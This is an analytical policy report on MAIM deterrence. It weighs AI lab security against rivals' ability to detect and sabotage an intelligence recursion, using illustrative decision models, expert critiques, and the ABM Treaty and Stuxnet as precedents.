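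The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very unsure about it. If invited reviewers with internal data can't tell a slight acceleration from a near tripling, a spy with some stolen messages will probably do worse.

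The public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes unreleased models. METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz is impatient with this surprise, because people inside the laboratories had been announcing the acceleration loudly. He has a point, but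 a Chinese intelligence analyst would have to consider that a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to talk up its progress.

Official reports can mislead in the other direction. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the real figure might be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, so a rival that relied on public documents would have learned of this possibility about sixteen weeks late.

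OpenAI made a different choice that month when its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's log-perplexity figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

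Pachocki acknowledges that the figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but he thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify revealing this. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calls the release "great and rare transparency" from a closed lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

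A rival government can use the OpenAI curve to see the pace of improvement, but not whether AI systems or people are responsible for it. No outsider can repeat the test, because OpenAI ran it on its own private code. A project preparing a bid for dominance could also stop publishing its results, although a sudden silence would itself be a warning.

Neither disclosure put any model weights at risk. A laboratory can reveal how fast it is improving while keeping its weights secure, so strong weight security doesn't have to stop a rival from tracking its progress. But the rival then depends on what the laboratory is willing to disclose.

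### The timing test

Breakout time is how long a project needs to get from permitted activity to a decisive capability. A threat of sabotage can work only if a rival can finish before then:

time to detect + time to decide + time to disable < breakout time

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that the sabotage succeeds, and that better security slows detection without slowing anything else.

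| Case | Breakout time | Detect | Decide | Disable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security, slow breakout | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | 3 months to spare |
| Better security, slow breakout | 6 months | 4 months | 1 month | 1 month | Nothing to spare |
| Weak security, fast breakout | 3 weeks | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | About 10 weeks late |
| Better security, fast breakout | 3 weeks | 4 months | 1 month | 1 month | About 23 weeks late |

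If a breakout takes six months and a rival needs two months to decide to act and disable the project, the rival has to detect the breakout in less than four. A drafter can therefore also express the ceiling on security as a time limit on detection, which a laboratory exceeds once a rival can no longer detect a breakout in that time.

The table also shows that, with these delays, the two recommendations conflict only if breakout takes more than three months and at most six. MAIM fails at both levels of security if breakout is faster, and passes at both if it is slower. Someone convinced that breakout will take a few weeks therefore has no reason to keep laboratories insecure for MAIM's sake, because the rival would be too late anyway.

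Detection may take longer than one month. METR's team needed 11 weeks with the company's help, although some of that time presumably went into writing and agreeing on redactions. If a rival also took 11 weeks, it would have about six weeks to spare in a six-month breakout. If it took 16 weeks, the time between Anthropic's July models and METR's review, it would have little more than a week to spare.

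A government could save time by deciding in advance what it would do and what evidence it would require. That might cut the decision from a month to a few days, but it would also leave officials less time to discover that the evidence was wrong. The government could also prepare the sabotage beforehand, but this often means keeping hidden access to the rival's systems, which better security tends to remove.

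A drafter has to apply the test in both directions, because MAIM is supposed to restrain both the United States and China. If the Chinese government could detect an American breakout in one month, but the American government needed four months to detect a Chinese one, the threat would restrain only the United States.

### How long would breakout take?

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They suggest that even a tenfold speed-up overall would fit a decade of AI development into a year. If superintelligence were five years of ordinary research away when the recursion began, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to six months, and a speed-up of about 87 times would cut it to three weeks. Both breakout times in the table are therefore compatible with their scenario, depending on how much waiting for chips and experiments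 slows the AI researchers down.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time. David Abecassis had warned in *Refining MAIM*, MIRI's critique, that a recursion might go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. He also objects that the start of a recursion is about the last point at which a rival could react. A company may already be using the same AI systems for permitted work, such as writing software, so there is very little difference between acceptable use and a bid for dominance.

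Evidence from 2026 gives some support to each side. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version. Hendrycks and Khoja have roughly that timescale in mind. METR found research speeding up while people were still directing it, so a rival might have some warning before full automation.

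But a gradual acceleration has no obvious starting point. Abecassis compares it to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. AI might do 40% of a laboratory's research one month and 45% the next, and no single step would look like the beginning of a recursion. A rival that waits for full automation may find that the project has already made most of its progress.

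Breakout time will probably also shrink. Barnett and Scher warn that it may be very short once AI can automate AI research, even for a project with limited computing power. To lengthen it again, states might have to delete their most capable systems and return to weaker ones, and a rival would have difficulty confirming that they had done so. A strategy that passes the timing test today could therefore fail it in two years, even if security doesn't change.

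On present evidence, months seems the better guess for how long a breakout would take. But a rival that guesses wrong gets no second chance, so it will probably plan for the shortest breakout it considers reasonably likely. That makes it more inclined to act early, on weaker evidence.

### Arnold's observability argument

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that the United States and China can't watch each other well enough for MAIM to be stable. A state might miss a real breakthrough and let its rival get superintelligence first, or it might mistake harmless activity for a threat. In his example, the American government sees China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud-computing programme.

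He gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. The first is that MAIM's supporters pay most attention to computing power, chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies spent on frontier models, and officials from two US administrations admitted that it had surprised them. The 2026 evidence supports him on this point. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, so a rival counting chips from a satellite would have missed it.

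His second reason is speed. If a breakthrough could come within days, a government that sees worrying signs has to choose between waiting for better information and attacking at once. Each side knows the other faces this choice, so either may attack because it expects to be attacked, even if neither has begun a recursion.

The third is the number of places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, some with several sites, and others in allied countries. He thinks China has the easier task, because security at Western laboratories is lax and open societies are easier to spy on. Chinese companies often publish their models, which helps American analysts, but their laboratories are harder to infiltrate. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI-assisted inspections will help once development is less centralised. Arnold objects that the tools for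 such inspections don't exist and may not be ready in time.

Finally, spying can itself cause a crisis. The access that lets a spy check whether a project is dangerous also lets the spy steal ideas that would help their own country catch up, and the victim can't easily tell which purpose the spy has. Each side may respond with more secrecy, or with false information that makes its projects look less advanced than they are. Weight security adds to Arnold's problem here, because a laboratory that wants to stop thieves has to keep out observers as well.

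False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. As an invented example, suppose that a rival project has a 5% chance of being in a recursion at the time of a given check, and that outside signs raise an alarm in 90% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. Real alarms then make up 4.5% of all checks and false ones 9.5%, so only about a third of alarms are right. If a source inside the laboratory cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, more than four in five would be right. Losing a good source could lead to unnecessary attacks as well as missed breakouts.

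Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs come with any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM's proposals for communication and transparency would reduce the danger. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rivals would be calmer without MAIM, but a weaker one to Arnold, who calls MAIM a necessary starting point and wants states to track more kinds of evidence and agree on clear thresholds for action. He asks whether a government could tell when to carry out the threat, and that question remains even if governments would see just as little under other strategies.

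### The circularity charge

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to rely on more than spies. They write that the threat of sabotage gives states "the leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals, such as inspection". Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can credibly threaten to act on a red line only if it can see when a rival crosses it. If the state needs inspections to see that, it can't use the threat to obtain them.

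He sees one way out, which is to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as harmless AI projects or assets outside AI. A state can do that without knowing what is happening inside a laboratory. But this is blackmail, as he says, and its targets would have good reason to resist. It would also replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, and any transparency a state gained this way would need very close checking.

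Hendrycks and Khoja don't explicitly address the circularity charge, but their essay contains an answer. They write that deterrence can begin with what each nation can do alone and "mature into a system of international verification". Spies provide enough information for a rough threat, the threat makes inspections attractive, and inspections then support more precise threats. They add that red lines can start out vague and become clearer as states talk. For example, they note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that no rival seems eager to test exactly where that limit is.

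The power grid example doesn't quite fit. Everyone would notice if the American grid went down, so the only uncertainty is how much damage would provoke a response. With an intelligence recursion, a rival may not know that anything has happened. Clarifying a red line through talks wouldn't help the rival detect that someone had crossed it.

The rest of the answer works as long as spies can get in at the beginning. They probably can at today's laboratories, in which case the argument isn't circular. But Abecassis would be right about a laboratory close to SL5, which spies mostly couldn't get into. A government that wants to follow both recommendations would therefore have to agree on inspections while its rivals can still see in, because those rivals will have much less basis for a threat once the laboratories are secure.

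### Red lines that show from outside

States could also choose red lines that rivals can monitor without spies. Abecassis wants to move the line from automated research to an earlier stage, either the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. These activities take years and leave physical traces, so a rival would have longer to respond and could monitor even a laboratory with excellent weight security.

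A limit on how capable a model may be would be much harder to monitor, because a foreign government would have to judge the model's abilities from a distance. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and its abilities can keep growing after training as people find better ways to use it. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended it.

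Visible red lines have a serious drawback, because large data centres also run services that have nothing to do with a bid for dominance. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of AI's benefits, since it aims to prevent advanced AI development for the time being. Better algorithms would also let a project do more with the same chips, so states would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become the weakest point of such a system as the limit falls. States would also have to set a limit that companies have not already passed. A limit of one gigawatt per site would rule out the eleven-gigawatt campus that developers are planning in Texas.

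## Work out what a rival does once covert sabotage no longer works

A rival superpower that can't secretly sabotage a well-secured laboratory can still attack it with missiles, which none of the measures that protect weights would stop. The rival has to choose between attacking openly and tolerating the project. An open attack might start a war that covert sabotage would have avoided. Tolerating the project avoids war, but it also means that deterrence has failed and the laboratory's government can pursue dominance without interference.

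A drafter needs to know which of these failures to expect, because the remedy for one tends to cause the other. For example, a threat of massive retaliation makes the rival less likely to launch a missile strike but more likely to do nothing.

### A small decision model

A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how the same security can cause either failure. Doing nothing is worth zero to the rival, and it values an attack like this:

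value of attack = chance of success × harm averted − escalation cost

The harm averted is how much worse off the rival would be if the project succeeded. The escalation cost is what the rival expects to suffer for attacking, mostly through retaliation. Suppose a missile strike has an 80% chance of success and an escalation cost of 50, while covert sabotage has an escalation cost of 5. Better security lowers only the chance that covert sabotage works.

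If the harm averted is 100, a strike is worth 0.8 × 100 − 50, or 30, to the rival. Covert sabotage that works 60% of the time is worth 55, so the rival prefers it. If the chance of success falls to 35%, covert sabotage is also worth 30, and below that the rival strikes. So if the laboratory improves its security until covert sabotage works 30% of the time instead of 40%, the rival switches to a strike, and the laboratory's chance of losing the project rises from 40% to 80%.

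If the harm averted is only 50, a strike is worth −10, so the rival never launches one. It uses covert sabotage while the chance of success is above 10%, and below that it does nothing.

The same sums for other values give the following thresholds, rounded where necessary.

| Chance that covert sabotage works | Does nothing if the harm is | Uses covert sabotage if the harm is | Strikes if the harm is |
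|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | below 8 | 8 to 225 | above 225 |
| 35% | below 14 | 14 to 100 | above 100 |
| 20% | below 25 | 25 to 75 | above 75 |
| 10% | below 50 | 50 to 64 | above 64 |
| 5% | below 62.5 | never | above 62.5 |

As security improves, the range of fear about the project in which the rival uses covert sabotage shrinks from both ends, and it disappears once sabotage's chance of success falls to 8%. After that, the rival either launches a missile or does nothing, and a small difference in how much it fears the project determines which.

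In the first row, security is so weak that sabotage takes little effort and usually works, so the rival sabotages even projects that would do it little harm. A government then gains little protection by avoiding dangerous projects. Moderate security would confine sabotage to projects that seriously worry the rival, which is closer to how a red line should work. A supporter of MAIM therefore has some reason to want better security than laboratories would have if they made no effort.

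Weight security can also raise the harm a rival expects from the finished model, because a rival that expects to steal the model has less to fear from it. If the laboratory stops both theft and tampering, the rival might put the harm at 100 instead of 50 just as its chance of covert success falls below 35%. It would then prefer a missile strike to the spies and hackers it would otherwise have relied on.

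### What the model leaves out

The model makes the rival choose one attack, but a real government could try covert sabotage first and strike only if it failed. With a harm of 100, this is better for the rival than striking at once whenever covert sabotage has more than about a 7% chance of working. A rival with time to spare would therefore seldom start with missiles, but better security would make it more likely to use them eventually. If security cut the success rate of covert sabotage from 60% to 20%, the chance of a strike would rise from 40% to 80%. A rival in a hurry may not be able to try sabotage first, since each failed attempt takes time and may warn the victim.

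The rival may also be unsure whether there is anything to attack. In the earlier example of false alarms, only about a third of alarms were right when the rival had only outside signs to go on. With such poor visibility, a moderately worried government would reduce an expected harm of 100 to about 32, which is too little to justify a strike, and do nothing. A government that put the harm at 300 would still strike, and about two times in three it would hit a harmless project.

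The victim can also change these numbers to make a strike not worthwhile. A rival facing a harm of 100 no longer gains from a strike if the victim raises the escalation cost above 80 by threatening retaliation, or spreads its chips over enough sites to cut the strike's chance of success below 50%. Frelinger and Mueller hope for roughly this result from a more resilient American AI industry. They see it as successful deterrence of war, while a supporter of MAIM would see it as the end of deterrence against racing.

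Instead of doing nothing, the rival may keep attempting sabotage that rarely works. In a chapter on preventing attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that defences discourage an attack only if attacking costs something, and that some ways of attacking AI projects cost very little. If covert sabotage cost 0.5 instead of 5, a rival facing a harm of 50 would keep trying even if its chance of success were just over 1 in 100. The laboratory would then suffer constant minor sabotage that hardly slowed it down.

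The model also leaves out a rival's other choices, such as speeding up its own project or offering a deal. In the model, a successful attack averts the whole harm, although in practice most attacks would only postpone it.

### Deterrence that rests on missiles

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a race is in nobody's interest and consider MAIM as an alternative, but they doubt that missile strikes would remain a last resort. A state-backed project would probably be much better protected than today's laboratories. It might also use so many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software that even a superpower's top-priority operations would fail. Better surveillance could make insiders much less useful to a saboteur. Deterrence would then "depend solely on threatening ballistic attacks", which they consider dangerously unstable.

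In their example, one state wrongly believes that its opponent is training its most advanced model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has started to hide its work. To uphold deterrence, the state considers firing missiles at the site, which could lead to nuclear war. If it still had a covert option, the same mistake might lead to nothing worse than a wasted hacking operation.

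Security wouldn't have to be perfect for this to happen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would be enough for one frightened adversary to be unable to get in, or for those who got in to be unable to do enough damage. On the second point, they cite cyberattacks in recent wars, which have seldom severely damaged a chosen target even when leading cyber powers were involved. If hackers are that ineffective, the chance of covert success may already be low, and MAIM already depends on missiles more than its supporters suggest. Improving a laboratory's security would then reduce a rival's chance of covert sabotage by less than it seems.

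A project that reaches an intelligence recursion gains an enormous workforce of AI systems, and some of them can fix its security flaws. A government that promised not to fortify its laboratories might therefore break the promise without anyone deciding to, and its rival may lose its covert options in the weeks when it most wants them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence on these grounds, because a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they can't say which risk is greater. They add that MAIM can restrain leaders only if both sides already believe in it, and there may always be somebody who doesn't.

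The supporters of MAIM agree with much of this. Under *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, a reader quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as writing that if lesser measures falter, "some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks on datacenters". Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid drastic hardening because it would invite panic. Both sides therefore expect hardening to make missile strikes more tempting, but they disagree about whether anyone can keep security from reaching that point.

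### Would the threat stop a racing state?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made an early case against MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (March 2025). Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either superpower could hit hundreds of sites without nuclear weapons. He also thinks neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

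He also thinks the threat of a strike might encourage a state to hurry. A state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike could use it to prevent the strike. Hardening adds to this incentive by giving the project more time to finish. The RAND authors expect each side to watch the other with near paranoia and warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Their claim that halting a project costs a state about as much as losing it to sabotage is harder to answer. A formal model helps to explain why it matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

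V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage of nuclear war and I is the cost of acting at all. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for a prize above about 122. At a 10% chance, the prize has to exceed 9,100. These values are only an illustration, but they show how a surviving arsenal makes attack unattractive, and how a more destructive war makes it less attractive still.

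In this model, fear of disaster doesn't hold back a state racing to build AGI, even if everyone shares that fear. The winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser can't retaliate. Waiting doesn't reduce the danger of a global catastrophe either, because the other side may cause one anyway.

MAIM is meant to supply the missing restraint on racing. But if a sabotaged state loses only its project, which it would also lose by halting, the threat of sabotage is a weak deterrent. The state might as well race and see whether the sabotage works. As security improves, the sabotage becomes more likely to fail.

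Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that insists on racing. Rivals could push the state towards safer methods by tying their most serious threats to especially risky ones, such as an intelligence recursion. They could start with mild interference to show growing alarm and a willingness to go further. If the state still hardened its project and refused to negotiate, Hendrycks and Khoja write, its rivals could "justifiably consider sober next steps".

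The first part of this is reasonable, since a threat that changes how a state builds AI may be worth making even if it doesn't stop the state. The last part is a problem because Hendrycks and Khoja don't describe the sober next steps, and once a project is closed to spies and hackers, few options remain except missile strikes and attacks on unrelated targets. They therefore respond to the fear that MAIM won't deter by accepting more risk of the war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

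They also reject the RAND paper's description of a sabotage threat as "unilateral and coercive". They see the threat as self-defence and think the description fits the bid for total dominance instead. They may be right about the ethics, but the risk of escalation depends on how the victim sees the attack. An American president whose data centres had just been destroyed would be unlikely to accept that China was defending itself.

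### Can the victim deter the saboteur?

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with MAIM is that the victim may deter the attack by threatening to retaliate. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would run that risk even if it disabled a project by hacking, and a missile strike would probably be riskier. Its leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

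They also doubt that an attack would work. Owners can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere, and a determined government could put its chips where they are hard to hit. A rival that isn't confident of success can't make a convincing threat, so the victim can undermine the threat with defences as well as retaliation.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection judges MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, although MAIM needs neither retaliation nor proof of who was responsible. Their reply works fairly well for covert sabotage, because a government that can't tell who spoiled its training run will find it hard to punish anyone. Kreps and colleagues note that covert attacks weaken deterrence by punishment for this reason. But everyone would know who launched a missile strike, so once security has closed off the covert options, Wildeford and Delaney's objection applies almost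 in full.

Hendrycks and Khoja's power grid example also counts against their own argument. If the threat of a nuclear response protects the grid from cyberattack, it may also protect the power supply of an AI data centre, which is one of the main targets on their escalation ladder.

Governments regard AI training as normal and missile attacks on data centres as outrageous, and Wildeford and Delaney also think this would have to change before MAIM could work. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival projects, and cyber commands need little excuse to prepare attacks on data centres. That is true, but it shows only that governments would prepare for espionage and cyberattacks, and an air force needs much more than a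 standing mandate to bomb another superpower.

Wildeford and Delaney think domestic politics might lead an American government to refuse a sensible settlement because it would look like giving in to blackmail, or to accept a bad one because voters feared a war.

### Delay and denial

David Abecassis's critique for MIRI lists conditions for successful deterrence, including that the threatened harm must outweigh what the racing state could gain. He thinks MAIM fails here because sabotage only delays a project. Developers can return to an earlier copy of a model. Somebody would probably notice a destructive computer worm and switch the machines off while much of the hardware was still undamaged, and missiles would have trouble reaching enough sites. He argues that a delay isn't much of a deterrent if the state could gain world dominance.

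MAIM would therefore also have to threaten punishment against assets unrelated to AI, which he regards as more dangerous than denial. The arithmetic at the start of the report shows how severe that punishment might have to be. If the lead is worth 100 times the cost of trying for it, and sabotage works only one time in five, a punishment imposed only when sabotage succeeds must do harm equal to nearly four times the value of the lead to deter an attempt. If rivals punish every attempt, the harm must equal about four-fifths of the lead's value. Better security raises both figures because it makes sabotage less reliable.

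Delay also changes which attacks are practical. Suppose a rival needs to hold a project back for five years and each attack delays it by one. If each missile strike brought the rival a loss of 50, five would bring a loss of 250, far more than a harm of 100, although later strikes might add less if the countries were already at war. Five successful rounds of covert sabotage would bring a loss of 25. A rival that can only delay a project needs an attack it can repeat without large losses, and good security takes away covert sabotage, which would meet that need.

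Abecassis offers some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race. In those he has seen, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's projects in secret, and both keep developing AI, but more slowly. He has not yet seen spying, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes halt AI development, though he says his sample is small.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) gives a more alarming account. It reports that in Intelligence Rising, probably one of the games Abecassis means, governments that feel they are falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has been growing over time. The two accounts are compatible, since players may attack and still fail to stop the project.

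These games are better evidence about what people would decide than about whether a strike would work. Players can show how people react when they think they are losing, although the strikes they order don't kill anyone. Whether a strike stops the project depends on the rules or the person running the game.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds constant sabotage, using a formal model that starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. As an invented example, suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim 1. Each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. In Root's model, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, although cooperation would produce the most economic growth. Adding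 destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation appear only when he includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

In Root's basic game, both sides sabotage each other whether or not anyone has crossed a red line, so a state gets no protection by holding back. This sabotage slows AI down but doesn't deter anyone from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss red lines and match their response to the threat, which would help make sabotage conditional. A government would still have to give up easy attacks on projects it could tolerate.

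They answer Abecassis on delay largely as they answer the RAND authors. They think pressure is worthwhile even if it doesn't stop a project, and they hope only to hold off dangerous projects for some years while states develop inspections. This sensible aim lowers the standard that sabotage has to meet, but it also makes MAIM depend more on methods that a rival can use repeatedly.

Abecassis acknowledges, in MAIM's favour, that leaders are often more cautious than a calculation of average gains would suggest, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them. But fear of a rival could also make them reckless, and a government might let private companies race because it was afraid of spoiling its only chance to win.

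### How likely is an attack?

The most important number in the model is how much harm the rival expects, and experts disagree widely about it. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would give its owner only limited power to coerce a state with well-protected nuclear forces. If China's leaders agree, they have less to fear from an American lead and less reason to attack. But they have just as much reason to fear that the Americans will lose control of their AI, which would harm China however well protected its nuclear forces were.

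Mazarr thinks superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will give one side absolute dominance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* he writes that, according to most reports, Chinese officials expect a gradual competition and see no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. Mueller warns, however, that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. China might also be content to follow closely behind and concentrate on stealing American research, which would make sabotage counterproductive. Securing model weights would make that strategy harder and remove one of China's reasons for restraint.

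*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that might lead a state to attack. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

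That second finding fits awkwardly with MAIM, which assumes that the attacker is the state that is behind. A state that already has AGI may expect to win a war with few losses, so its escalation cost is lower. In the model, lowering that cost from 50 to 20 makes a strike worthwhile at a harm of 25. The leader's sabotage would then protect its dominance, and the laggard would have good reason to want strong security. A rule against hardening would leave the laggard exposed to that sabotage.

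Delaney's 25% estimate is the most explicit attempt to combine the steps, though it is only one analyst's judgement. He multiplies the probabilities that China fears disempowerment (70%), that sabotage causes a six-month delay (60%) and that the United States retreats (60%). Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so he can multiply them even if the steps are correlated. But the probabilities are hard to estimate. Delaney says China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back, so the second depends partly on a guess about the third.

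The attacks he considers range from hacking and covert sabotage through assassinations and missile strikes to nuclear detonations, and he thinks China is much less likely to use the more severe ones. He expects China to start with the milder ones, which would let it show that it was serious and leave time to negotiate. He also notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little action, so the Americans might think it was bluffing until it acted. If security prevented the early, mild attacks, China would have to find a more dangerous way to show that it was serious.

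A drafter can use his figures to see which failure is more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that strong security halves the chance that China sabotages effectively, because only severe methods still work. Suppose it also halves the chance that the United States backs down, because a missile attack would anger the country more than a spoiled training run. The overall figure falls from 25% to about 6%. Even if being unable to steal the weights raises the first figure to 90%, the total is only about 8%. On these assumptions, China would sabotage effectively in 27% of cases, and the United States would refuse to back down in more than two-thirds of those. In the other 73%, nothing would delay the American project by as much as six months.

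## Test the reasoning against missile defence and Iran's enrichment plants

The idea that hardening pushes rivals towards missile strikes has so far rested on invented numbers, tabletop games and expert judgement. Two historical cases offer a better test. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles, but they kept their weapon designs secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite this as a precedent for MAIM. Iran buried one uranium-enrichment plant and probably lost machines to a cyberattack at another. The United States and Israel bombed both plants in 2025.

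### A treaty to stay vulnerable

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Each country could defend two sites, its capital and one field of long-range missiles. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, each site could have at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, and the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. The treaty's first article, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, bans defending the whole country or preparing "a base for such a defense". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) adds that both countries gave up developing systems based at sea, in the air or in space. They later reduced the limit to one site each.

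Both governments accepted this because a good shield would have made a first strike more tempting. A state with one could destroy most of its enemy's missiles on the ground and shoot down the few that were left. The enemy would foresee this and build more missiles, or fire early in a crisis. Under the treaty, each country left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through (Russian Life, *1972 ABM Treaty*, 2008). Even if each of the 200 permitted interceptors had destroyed a warhead, 800 warheads from an attack of 1,000 would have landed.

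The treaty was also part of a bargain. The US Department of State (1972) submitted it to the president together with an interim agreement limiting offensive missiles. A government that unilaterally leaves its data centres unhardened gets no such promise in return.

Neither side became more open about how its warheads worked. The treaty didn't require it, because satellites could count launchers and large radars without revealing what was inside a warhead. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide from them what the treaty limited. For nearly thirty years, then, two rivals kept their warhead designs secret from each other while each left the other able to retaliate, which is good evidence that secrecy and vulnerability can coexist.

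The United States and the Soviet Union could stay vulnerable and still keep their secrets more easily than AI projects could, because the secrets and the vulnerability were in different places. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left their cities exposed, but it didn't open their weapons laboratories to saboteurs, and both countries protected missiles in hardened silos and hid others in submarines. MAIM would leave the AI project itself exposed, and its secrets would be in the same building.

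The precedent therefore supports a narrower rule than MAIM's. States could agree not to bury data centres or surround them with air defences, and could check compliance by satellite. Laboratories could still guard their weights as closely as they liked. But this rule would reliably preserve only the threat of a missile strike, the most dangerous way to attack a project directly.

### How the treaty ended

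President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it withdrew on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. He said the country was leaving because the treaty kept it from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and rogue states.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defence so that the superpowers could still strike each other. By 2001 the American government wanted a nationwide defence against countries such as North Korea, which the treaty prohibited. A state that agreed to limit its laboratories' security so that China could still sabotage them could come under similar pressure to exceed that limit once a pariah state learned to steal weights.

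Russia did not respond with force. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russian security. In 2018 he presented new weapons designed to get past American defences and said they were a response to the withdrawal. This was a milder reaction than critics of hardening fear. But Russia had thousands of warheads and could take its time. A state that expected its rival to reach superintelligence within months would not have sixteen years to develop a new weapon.

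### What the cyberattack on Natanz achieved

The ABM Treaty is a precedent for mutual vulnerability, but it involved no sabotage. Iran's nuclear programme is a closer match for the sabotage part of MAIM, since outside powers repeatedly tried to disable the programme before it could produce a bomb.

Iran's main uranium enrichment plant was at Natanz, where it used fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, was built to damage such equipment while hiding its presence. The plant's control systems weren't connected to the internet, which made the attack harder but didn't prevent it. Someone probably carried the worm in without knowing it.

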